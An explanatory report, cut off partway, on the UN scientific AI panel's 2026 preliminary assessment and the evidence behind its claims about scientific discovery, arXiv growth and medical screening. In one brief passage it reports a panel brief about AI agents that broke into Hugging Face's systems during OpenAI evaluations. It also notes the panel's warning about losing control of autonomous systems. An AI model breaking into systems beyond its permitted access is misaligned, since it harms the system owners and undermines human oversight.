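# The UN scientific panel's 2026 assessment of AI: its opportunities and risks, from scientific discovery to AI agents

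## The UN panel and its July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a group of 40 experts whom the United Nations General Assembly appointed to tell governments what research shows about the benefits and dangers of AI. Its first assessment, the 58-page *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, came out on 1 July 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

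UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and in September 2024 its members proposed both the scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI, according to the chronology in Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Member states took up both proposals that month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly created the two institutions by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325 (2025).

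The Assembly asked the panel for one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs whenever the members think them necessary. It told them to synthesise existing research, so the panel runs no experiments of its own. It also told them to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may report that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, but it may not tell a parliament which law to pass. Bengio and Ressa left out policy recommendations to keep the work from becoming politicised, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. The members still come close to giving advice in places. They write, for instance, that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, though they name no particular law.

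More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call for members in the autumn of 2025, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Guterres chose 40 of them, 19 women and 21 men, and the Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 for three years. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer, and must disclose their conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The 40 come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Critics doubt that these rules are enough, including Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel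 on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*.

The AI panel differs greatly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the obvious model for such a body. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. He explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help set the climate panel's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, and that a full cycle takes six to seven years. No government or UN office approves what the AI panel writes. This lets the panel publish every year and gives governments no approval stage at which to weaken a finding, but it also removes a layer of checking. Governments could not agree on rules of procedure and left them out of the resolution, so the panel's members had to work out their own while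 already writing.

### Three months of drafting

The members first met on 3 March 2026. Bengio described their method to the General Assembly on 19 June, in a briefing available as a machine-made transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). Members ranked the subjects they felt best placed to work on and formed seven working groups. Each group drafted its own part, with a volunteer to keep it on schedule, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole panel met in person once, for three days in Madrid in April. The rest of the work was done in more than 60 virtual meetings. A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made the urgent decisions about the text.

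The report shows signs of haste. In the executive summary, for example, the panel writes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body, the figure is "roughly 60%", the starting year is 1940, and the claim covers only the United States. Having seven groups draft in parallel and then summarizing their work would produce slips like this, so it is safest to check any striking number against the original study.

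The panel describes the result as a "broad consensus". According to the disclaimer at the front, the panel as a whole is responsible for the content, but no member has to endorse every point. The members declare "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings (presumably meaning "unanimous"). The report includes no dissenting notes, so readers cannot tell whether a given sentence had 40 supporters or a bare majority.

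Ressa told the Assembly that getting 40 people to agree makes a text more moderate, and that governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This seems fair for the general warnings, which any member could have contested in the weekly plenaries. It is a poor guide to individual figures, which don't become more accurate because 40 people didn't object to them. The report's 386 references range from controlled experiments in scientific journals to preprints, newspaper stories and AI companies' announcements about their own models. Several central claims, including the one that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill, rest on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of other people's research with Bengio as its first-named author. Some of the panel's statements are therefore two steps removed from any measurement.

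### What the report covers and what it leaves out

The report covers seven domains, taken from the working groups' subjects: the science of AI and where it is heading; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security, systems and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, individual flourishing and child safety; and management, governance and reliability.

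The rest of this report gives the most space to four subjects that cut across these domains. The first is scientific discovery, where the panel reports some of its largest measured gains. The second is AI agents, which plan and use tools to pursue a goal with little human direction. The third, which the panel raises repeatedly, is the concentration of power in the few firms and countries that can build the strongest systems. The fourth is risk management, which lags behind what AI can do. This leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late.

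The report does not cover military AI because the General Assembly confined the panel to the non-military domain. This restriction became tighter during the negotiations. A UN General Assembly draft of June 2025 applied it to the resolution itself, and the draft of 17 July 2025 extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", wording that the final text kept. The panel therefore does not discuss lethal autonomous weapons or software that picks targets for armed forces. Its members also read the restriction as excluding military chemical and biological dangers, but they consider the misuse of such technologies by non-state groups to be within scope.

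The boundary is hard to maintain in practice. The panel spends two pages on AI models that find flaws in widely used software, and such models would be as useful to an army's hackers as they are to criminals or a bank's security team. A defence ministry could learn a good deal from the report about what these tools can do, but nothing about how armed forces use them.

The report has other gaps because time was short and evidence was thin. The members write that they set out to cover only some of the most pressing opportunities and risks. They also list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains across an economy and how much AI raises the danger of deliberately created pandemics.

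The panel calls the report preliminary, and in its press release of 1 July 2026 it promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. It presented the preliminary findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the meantime, the panel is issuing thematic briefs. It announced the first on 21 September, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). That brief concerns AI agents that broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating the agents. UNIN, the UN's innovation network, listed another, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, on 20 November. The panel members' three-year terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review of the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

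### What the panel means by AI

The panel broadly describes AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act. Modern systems all learn from data. Engineers give a system a very large number of examples rather than writing out rules for recognising a tumour or translating a sentence. A training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples, which can be texts, images and code that people have made. A system can also learn by acting in the world or in a simulation and observing the results.

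General-purpose AI can do, or adapt to do, a wide variety of tasks, while task-specific AI does one defined job, such as reading mammograms. The panel says its report is mainly about general-purpose systems, and most of its graver warnings concern them. But it credits mainly task-specific systems for measurable gains in science, health, education and agriculture, and adds that these systems are easier to govern where the stakes are high. The best-documented benefits and the worst dangers therefore come, to a large extent, from different systems. A government could in principle encourage one kind and restrain the other, but it would miss that option if it judged AI as a single thing.

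A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of organisations have enough compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, to train one. Researchers compare models using standard tests called benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning at doctoral level, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% by the spring of 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Progress on these questions has been very fast, but they all have known answers, so the scores are weaker evidence of how well models handle work that doesn't. Once all the leading models score close to 100% on a benchmark, researchers can no longer use it to tell which of them is stronger.

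Most of the general-purpose systems in the news are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their basic training consists of predicting text one token at a time, where a token is a unit usually somewhat smaller than a word. The model learns the probability P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) of each possible token xₜ given all the tokens before it, and training raises the probability it assigns to the token that came next in the actual text. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Text contains many kinds of regularities, from grammar and style to patterns of reasoning and traces of what people want, and a model has to learn them to predict well.

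The same training explains why a language model can write a fluent paragraph around a false claim. The panel draws this explanation from *The Fiction Machine* (2025), an essay by Léon Bottou and panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. They argue that a model stores sentences as templates and also learns transformations that turn one sentence into others, such as changing the tense, swapping the subject, paraphrasing or translating. Many of these transformations keep a sentence fluent and plausible, but far fewer keep it true. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" stays true when reworded as "Warsaw was Marie Curie's birthplace", but replacing Curie's name with Albert Einstein's produces an equally fluent sentence that is false.

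True sentences are a small, irregular subset of fluent ones. Transforming a true sentence nearly always produces another fluent sentence, but often a false one, and these errors accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each transformation independently keeps a sentence fluent 99% of the time and true 90% of the time. After ten transformations, the sentence has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of still being fluent but about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of still being true. Researchers call the resulting falsehoods hallucinations. The reader sees only that the output is fluent, and the panel warns that people often treat confident wording as a sign of reliability.

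This is a way of thinking about the problem and doesn't give an error rate for any actual model. It also fits the basic stage of training best. Developers now add further stages, some of which use programmatic feedback, where software checks the model's answer. If a program has to run or a calculation has to come out right, training can reward correctness directly. No such automatic check exists for most statements about people, events or a patient's symptoms, and there fluency remains a poor guide to truth. The panel gives medicine as an example. A chatbot can save a clinic time by organizing notes, which mostly involves structuring text it has been given. People also ask the same chatbot what their symptoms mean, and a fluent but wrong answer can do serious harm.

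## How AI speeds up scientific discovery

AI now helps researchers read the literature, predict results, run experiments, check their findings and write them up, but different systems do different parts and fail in different ways. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relies mainly on three figures: AlphaFold's 200 million predicted protein structures, a roughly 60% cut in the work of screening literature, and a more than tenfold gain in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots run them. All three rest on real results, but none measures how much faster scientists make discoveries.

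The panel is also inconsistent about which kind of AI produced these results. Its executive summary presents the screening and laboratory figures as evidence of what AI agents can do, but its chapter on science, health, education and agriculture attributes the laboratory result to task-specific AI. The second description fits the original studies better, because neither depended on a general-purpose model planning its own work. Chemists sometimes call the decision-making software in a self-driving laboratory an "AI agent", which may explain the inconsistency.

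### Reading the literature

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every relevant publication on a question. They search databases with broad terms, often collect thousands of articles, and then screen them by reading titles and abstracts and discarding the irrelevant ones.

The 60% figure comes from a 2024 study by Chan and colleagues, *Assessing the article screening efficiency of artificial intelligence for Systematic Reviews*, published in the Journal of Dentistry. They tested ASReview, a program that ranks articles by how likely they are to be relevant. The reviewer first gives it examples of relevant and irrelevant articles. The program learns to tell them apart and ranks the rest, and the reviewer reads from the top.

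Chan and colleagues tried this on six topics in periodontics, the branch of dentistry that deals with the gums and other tissues around the teeth. On average, all the relevant articles appeared in the first 39.8% of the ranking, so the rest didn't need detailed screening. Changing the number and mix of starting examples made no significant difference.

This is decent evidence that ranking helps, though six topics from one dental specialty can't show how well it works elsewhere. The panel's wording, "in some settings", is fair. Knowing when to stop is a harder problem. If a search returns 1,000 articles and the last relevant one is ranked 398th, a reviewer who reaches it can tell that relevant articles have become rare, but not that none are left. Stopping at 300 could miss a study that would have changed the review's conclusion. Reading on to 700 would be safer, but would give up half of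 the saving. The 60% is therefore closer to what a reviewer would save by knowing exactly when to stop than to what a cautious reviewer will save.

Screening is also only one part of a review. Somebody still has to design the search, extract the data, judge the quality of each study and combine the results, and ASReview does none of this. A chatbot can summarise the remaining articles, but its summary may contain fluently written errors, and checking it against the articles uses up some of the time saved.

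### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment often took a year or more of expensive work, according to *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by Google DeepMind. The company's AlphaFold 2 system predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It learned from structures that experimenters had already solved and from the sequences of related proteins. The related sequences help because two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution.

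The panel's figures match DeepMind's own. The company and EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, opened a free database of predictions in 2021 and expanded it to more than 200 million structures a year later. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, including over a million in low- and middle-income countries. DeepMind also says that solving all these structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. It presumably counted a year or more for each structure, as if one laboratory had solved them all in turn. Nobody would have attempted most of them, so the total is a poor measure of time saved.

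AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure and gives a confidence score for each part of it. Low scores often occur where a protein has no fixed shape. Many proteins change shape as they work, but even a correct prediction usually shows only one shape. Biologists still need further modelling and experiments to find out whether a drug will bind to a protein or what a mutation does to it. AlphaFold 3, a later version, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

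AlphaFold has not made experimenters redundant so far. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate of experimental structure determination has remained almost unchanged since July 2021, when biologists suddenly gained hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. If predictions were replacing experiments, one would expect that rate to fall, or experimenters to shift towards the proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. There was little sign of such a shift, according to *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and publication rates in the top general-interest journals stayed stable.

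Experimenters use AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a starting point. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays through a crystal of the protein and record the resulting pattern. The pattern lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the structure, so the usual method begins with a template, a rough guess based on a similar protein. For proteins with no similar protein of known structure, the probability that researchers used a template rose by 21 percentage points after AlphaFold's release. By the end of the period studied, more than half of these structures relied on an AlphaFold template.

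A second study, by the Innovation Growth Lab, looks more favourable. DeepMind cites it in reporting that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. DeepMind supported the study, but the lab kept full control of its methods and report. Both findings can be true, because Hill and Stein looked at the output of a whole field, while the 40% is an association between using the tool and producing more. Laboratories that were already more productive may have adopted AlphaFold sooner. Hill and Stein's result is more relevant to whether AlphaFold sped up structural biology as a whole.

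The panel also writes that AlphaFold has accelerated drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. The evidence for these practical effects is weaker than the evidence that scientists use it. DeepMind points out that clinical articles cite AlphaFold-related research twice as often as typical work in structural biology. But the Innovation Growth Lab also compared AlphaFold with other leading advances in the field, and called its effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research moderate and mixed. This may partly reflect how long medicines take to develop, since a drug project that began with the help of a structure predicted in 2022 would still need years of laboratory work and clinical trials.

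### Choosing and running experiments

The tenfold figure comes from *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona, Alsaiari and colleagues, 2025), a paper in Nature Chemical Engineering from a group at North Carolina State University. The group's self-driving laboratory makes quantum dots, semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across whose size determines the colour they glow. The dots in this study were made of cadmium selenide, which chemists have known how to make for decades.

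Pumps push solutions of cadmium and selenium through a heated tube less than a millimetre wide. The crystals grow on the way, so a longer residence time in the tube generally produces larger crystals and redder light. Sensors at the far end measure the colour and its purity. Besides residence time, the recipe's other five settings are two temperatures and three ratios between the liquids.

Earlier self-driving laboratories ran one steady-state experiment at a time, setting the pumps, waiting for the output to settle and then recording a result. The team assumed that settling takes four residence times, so a result for a five-minute residence time would take 20 minutes. The wait could be up to an hour per experiment, according to NC State's announcement, *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025).

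The new method removes most of the waiting. The pumps start at a speed that gives a one-minute residence time and then slow steadily, so each drop spends slightly longer in the tube than the one before. The sensors take a reading every half second. A single run therefore covers a range of residence times, while a steady experiment covers only one.

There is a complication, because a drop that reaches the sensor now entered the tube when the pumps were running faster. Alsaiari (2025), in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a master's thesis by one of the paper's lead authors, gives the correction. If the pump setting at time t corresponds to a residence time of τ₀ + αt, the drop at the sensor actually spent this long in the reactor:

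τ = (1 − e^(−α)) · e^(−αV_d/V_r) · (t + τ₀/α)

Here V_r is the volume of the reactor and V_d the volume of the tubing between the reactor and the sensor. The team used τ₀ = 1 minute and α = 0.6. Ten minutes into a run, the pump setting corresponds to seven minutes in the reactor, but the drop at the sensor spent only about 4.65 minutes there. The formula works only if drops stay in order and hardly mix with their neighbours. The team coiled and bent the tube to achieve this and checked the result with a dye.

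The researchers also compared 21 readings from the moving method with steady experiments on the same recipes. The colour of the light typically differed by 4.1 nanometres in wavelength. When they repeated one steady experiment nine times, the results varied by only about 1.2 nanometres. The moving method gives many more readings, but each is somewhat less accurate.

The team made 15 runs of 24 minutes each, 360 minutes in total, which yielded 234 results at half-minute steps of residence time. They calculated, without running the experiments, that the steady method would have taken 4,414 minutes to cover the same conditions, 12.3 times as long, and used 15.6 times as much liquid.

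This factor depends heavily on how finely one divides the range. A chemist who wanted a result only for each full minute from one to eight would need 144 minutes with the steady method and 24 minutes with one run, a sixfold gain. Alsaiari counts a reading every ten seconds, getting 720 data points where 15 steady experiments would give 15, a factor of 48. The readings within a run are also closely related, since only the residence time changes. All 234 results cover just 15 combinations of the other five settings. "Tenfold" is a reasonable round number for the amount of data, but the method doesn't help a chemist who needs a result for only one condition.

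### What the software contributed

The software's job was to find a recipe for a chosen colour. A statistical model learned from the 15 runs to predict the colour and purity that any recipe would produce, and how uncertain each prediction was. A second program, using a technique known as Bayesian optimisation, then chose what to try next. For most of its choices, it looked for the recipe x with the largest expected improvement:

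EI(x) = E[max(0, d_best − d(x))]

In this formula, d(x) is the distance between a recipe's result and the target, d_best is the smallest distance so far, and E is the average over possible results, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them. A recipe can score well because the model predicts a good result, or because the prediction is uncertain and the result might be very good. Each new result updates the model.

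The researchers set four target colours and allowed ten experiments for each. After training, the system's first tries missed the target wavelengths by between 1.6 and 4.3 nanometres, which is close given the accuracy of the training data. Purity took longer to improve. For the 540-nanometre target, the first sample's light was spread over about 41 nanometres and the eighth sample's over about 31, and a narrower spread means a purer colour. These results are a little less impressive than the university said in its announcement, which credited the system with finding the best candidates on the first try. Still, going from the first sample to continuous production within a day, as Alsaiari reports, is useful.

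The tenfold gain came from a new way of operating the pumps and sensors, not from this software, which a self-driving laboratory could use with either the new method or the old one. The 40 experiments that the program chose were all of the older, steady kind, so the new method sped up only the collection of the training data.

A person also chose the material, the target colours, the range of recipes to search and how to weigh colour against purity. The program can't detect that a different material would work better or that the target is a bad idea. AlphaFlow, an earlier system from the same university, is a better example of discovery, although people still defined what counted as a better result. According to Alsaiari, it began without knowledge of the conventional procedure for growing layered nanocrystals and found a more efficient sequence of steps that gave better optical properties.

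### From faster experiments to faster discovery

The panel describes the North Carolina result as "more than tenfold higher data throughput in materials discovery" in the body of its report, but as "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery" in the executive summary. The study supports only the first statement. Far more people will read the summary, and a minister who relied on it might expect a ten-year search for a better battery material to take one year.

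A simple formula shows how different the two claims are. Suppose experiments take up a share p of a project's time and become s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is known in computer science as Amdahl's law. If, for illustration, experiments take 30% of a project's time (p = 0.3) and become ten times faster (s = 10), they shrink to 3% of the original time. The other 70% stays the same, so the project runs 1/0.73 = 1.37 times faster, and a ten-year project would take about seven years and four months. Even instantaneous experiments would make the project only 1/0.7 = 1.43 times faster. Making experiments ten times faster would speed up the whole project tenfold only if they took all of its time.

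Gains at several stages add up. Suppose the same project also spends 20% of its time screening literature, and a program makes this 2.5 times faster by reducing the papers people have to read to 40% of the total. The remaining time is then 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.61, and the project runs 1.64 times faster. The work that AI hasn't sped up accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining time. In materials science, that work might include making the substance in bulk, testing whether it lasts, and persuading a manufacturer to use it.

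The formula doesn't account for researchers changing what they work on when a step becomes faster. A group that can test hundreds of recipes in a day may take on problems it would not have attempted before. AlphaFold had a similar effect when it supplied templates for proteins that had none. The figure of 1.37 assumes that people carry on with the same projects in the same way, so self-driving laboratories could do more for science than it suggests. But anyone who claims a much larger gain should be able to explain what else has changed.

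### Proofs that a computer can check

AI has progressed fastest in mathematics. The panel reports that the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with definite answers, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. These scores exclude the fourth and hardest tier. Several AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted the same achievement but called AI performance "jagged" because leading systems still failed at simpler-looking tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture.

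Models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

Then, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for s > 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Under the hypothesis, every zero of this function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has a real part of exactly ½. The zeros determine how far the prime numbers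 deviate from their average spacing, so the proof puts a tight limit on that deviation.

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, confirmed it with further computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His checks also covered a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the first.

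Automatic checking explains much of why progress came first in mathematics. A proof checker gives developers as much automatic feedback for training as they can use, and it lets a model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a probability q of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.001, 5,000 attempts give a chance of over 99%. This helps only if successful attempts can be reliably distinguished from thousands of plausible failures. In mathematics, a computer can do this with little computation. The quantum-dot laboratory takes 24 minutes per run, so just making 5,000 attempts would take 83 days of continuous work.

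Checking also stops errors from accumulating as they do in ordinary generated text. Lean rejects any faulty step, which makes it feasible to build a proof far longer than anyone could read.

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to check that this statement means what mathematicians intended. That is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short to state, but harder for a theory with hundreds of new definitions. Lean also can't check whether a theorem is interesting. A 17-million-line proof may show that a result is true without giving anyone much idea why, though the 76,000-line version should be easier to study.

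Biology, chemistry and materials science have nothing like Lean, but some parts of them come closer than others. In CASP, a regular competition, teams predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Anyone could see whose predictions were right, and AlphaFold 2 demonstrated its accuracy there in 2020. In the quantum-dot laboratory, a sensor scores each sample within minutes. Much of AI research can also be scored quickly and automatically, which makes it easier for AI agents to take on. It takes much longer to find out whether a medicine is safe or whether a new alloy will survive 20 years at sea. Software can shorten the list of candidates, but somebody still has to make and test those that remain.

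### More papers than people can check

AI has also made papers much easier to write, but the people who check them have not sped up as much. The clearest evidence comes from arXiv, a free online archive where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers, usually before formal peer review. Volunteer moderators check the submissions. arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016 and 20,569 in September 2024. In September 2026 it received 40,363, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit. Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024, and by about 40% a year over the next two years. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

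Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit only two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. There used to be a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, so moderators could deal with the few people who far exceeded it. 闻乐 (2026) explained in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected paper still counts towards the limit because a moderator has spent time on it.

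The limit did not bring the total down in its first month. arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One possible reason is that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around it by having different members submit. Another possible reason is that most of the growth comes from many people who each write one or two papers and so aren't affected by the limit. One month is too short to tell, but if the second explanation is right, a stricter limit per person wouldn't help much either.

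There is less evidence about the quality of papers than about their quantity. 闻乐 reports that arXiv's staff complain of papers with little content and of "salami papers", in which authors split one piece of research into several publications. Submissions in arXiv's main AI category have grown more than sixfold since 2024, while other categories have roughly doubled. This fits the suspicion that AI tools are inflating the number of submissions, but it doesn't prove that the average paper has become worse. Interest in AI has also grown enormously over the same period, and some authors are surely using the tools to write up good work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. Boboris accepts that AI makes parts of research faster and easier, and arXiv allows authors to use it.

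More papers put a burden on readers even if average quality holds up. If the number of papers doubles and the number of competent readers stays the same, each paper gets about half as much attention. Programs like ASReview can help readers find papers on a topic, but they sort by relevance, so a worthless paper on the topic can rank as high as a good one. Mathematicians can ask for a proof in Lean, which software can check, but a chemist who doubts a reported result usually has to repeat the experiment.

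## Benefits in health, education and farming, and what they depend on

A correct prediction helps a patient, a pupil or a farmer only if somebody acts on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets out the steps in between as a chain:

AI technology → access → adoption → diffusion → economic outcomes

Access means people can use the technology, for instance through a cloud service. Adoption means an organisation builds it into everyday work, which takes skills, data, money and often a change of routine. Diffusion is the technology's uneven spread across firms, sectors and countries. The panel argues that access alone doesn't bring benefits, and cites electricity as a precedent. Factories had electric power decades before their productivity clearly rose, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors.

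The panel described this chain with businesses in mind, but it makes the same argument about clinics, schools and farms, where the outcomes that matter are health, learning and food supply. Many of the studies it cites measure only results a step or two before those outcomes.

### Eye screening in India and Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Aravind Eye Hospitals in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu screens for the condition with software from Google and its sister company Verily. The software grades photographs of the back of the eye. It refers patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, patients with signs of related swelling near the centre of the retina, and anyone whose photographs it can't read.

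*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 patients screened. American eye specialists graded the same photographs as the software. The software graded 97.0% of the severe cases as severe and 96.4% of the patients without severe disease as less than severe. It graded four severe cases as moderate, which still led to a referral.

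Only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed severe disease, so even a small error rate among the other patients produces many false alarms. The share of "severe" grades that are correct is

(0.970 × 0.037) / (0.970 × 0.037 + 0.036 × 0.963) ≈ 0.51

where 0.036 is the proportion of patients without severe disease whom the software wrongly graded as severe. That is a reasonable price when a missed case can mean blindness, but somebody has to examine all these people. The software also found 21% of the photographs unreadable, against 13% for the specialists. Between unreadable photographs and grades of moderate or worse, more than a third of the sample met a criterion for referral. In a district with few eye doctors, such a queue could use up much of the benefit.

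The panel writes that this screening, together with an existing care network, saved "thousands of at-risk patients from preventable blindness". Brant and colleagues didn't measure that. They multiplied 600,000 by 3.7% to estimate that the software had referred 22,200 patients with severe disease. To get from there to people who kept their sight, one needs three more numbers:

sight saved = 22,200 × share treated × share whom treatment saves from blindness × share whom nobody would otherwise have caught in time

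If these were, for illustration, 60%, 30% and 50%, the answer would be about 2,000. The panel's "thousands" is therefore a plausible guess.

The second study the panel cites for its sentence about India took place in Thailand. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were trying out a Google system. Patients could wait up to ten weeks for a diagnosis, and the software was meant to give one in ten minutes, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. But poor lighting ruined photographs, and slow internet delayed results. In a Thai study at several sites, the software rejected 8% to 39% of images, according to a review in Retinal Physician.

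At first, every unreadable photograph led to an automatic referral, so a patient could travel and miss a day's work unnecessarily. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed these photographs and the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Aravind had more of this support in place. At its small "vision centres", technicians examined patients' eyes and an ophthalmologist reviewed the cases remotely, while at its hospitals ophthalmologists did full examinations. Only the diabetes clinics relied on the photographs and the software alone. The contrast between the two countries fits the panel's argument well, although it isn't a controlled comparison.

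### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence in the panel's health section comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Sweden's mammography programme. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

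Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily better. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Among 105,934 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if the upper end of that range was below 1.20, and it narrowly met that condition. Because the range includes 1, the trial doesn't show that AI reduced these cancers. The university's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", matches the count (82 with AI, 93 without), but chance could easily explain the difference.

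Sensitivity did rise significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. It is the share of all known cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women, since interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2. The remaining 1.2 might have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, or might never have caused harm. The paper favours the first explanation because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That seems likely for many of them, but it will take longer follow-up to know, and longer still to find out whether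 fewer women die.

Adoption was unusually easy here because Sweden already invited women for screening and treated the cancers it found. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says hospitals mainly have to connect the software to their existing IT systems. But performance can vary between locations. When researchers ran a Google mammography system at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed from the data they had tested it on, and they had to reset its threshold for raising an alarm. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports both this and strong results on 115,973 older mammograms.

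### Advice for health workers in Kenya and Rwanda

The evidence on breast screening covers a narrow task in a rich country. There is much less evidence that language models help in ordinary clinics. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026), a working paper from April, mentions only two earlier studies of language models supporting clinicians in live clinics.

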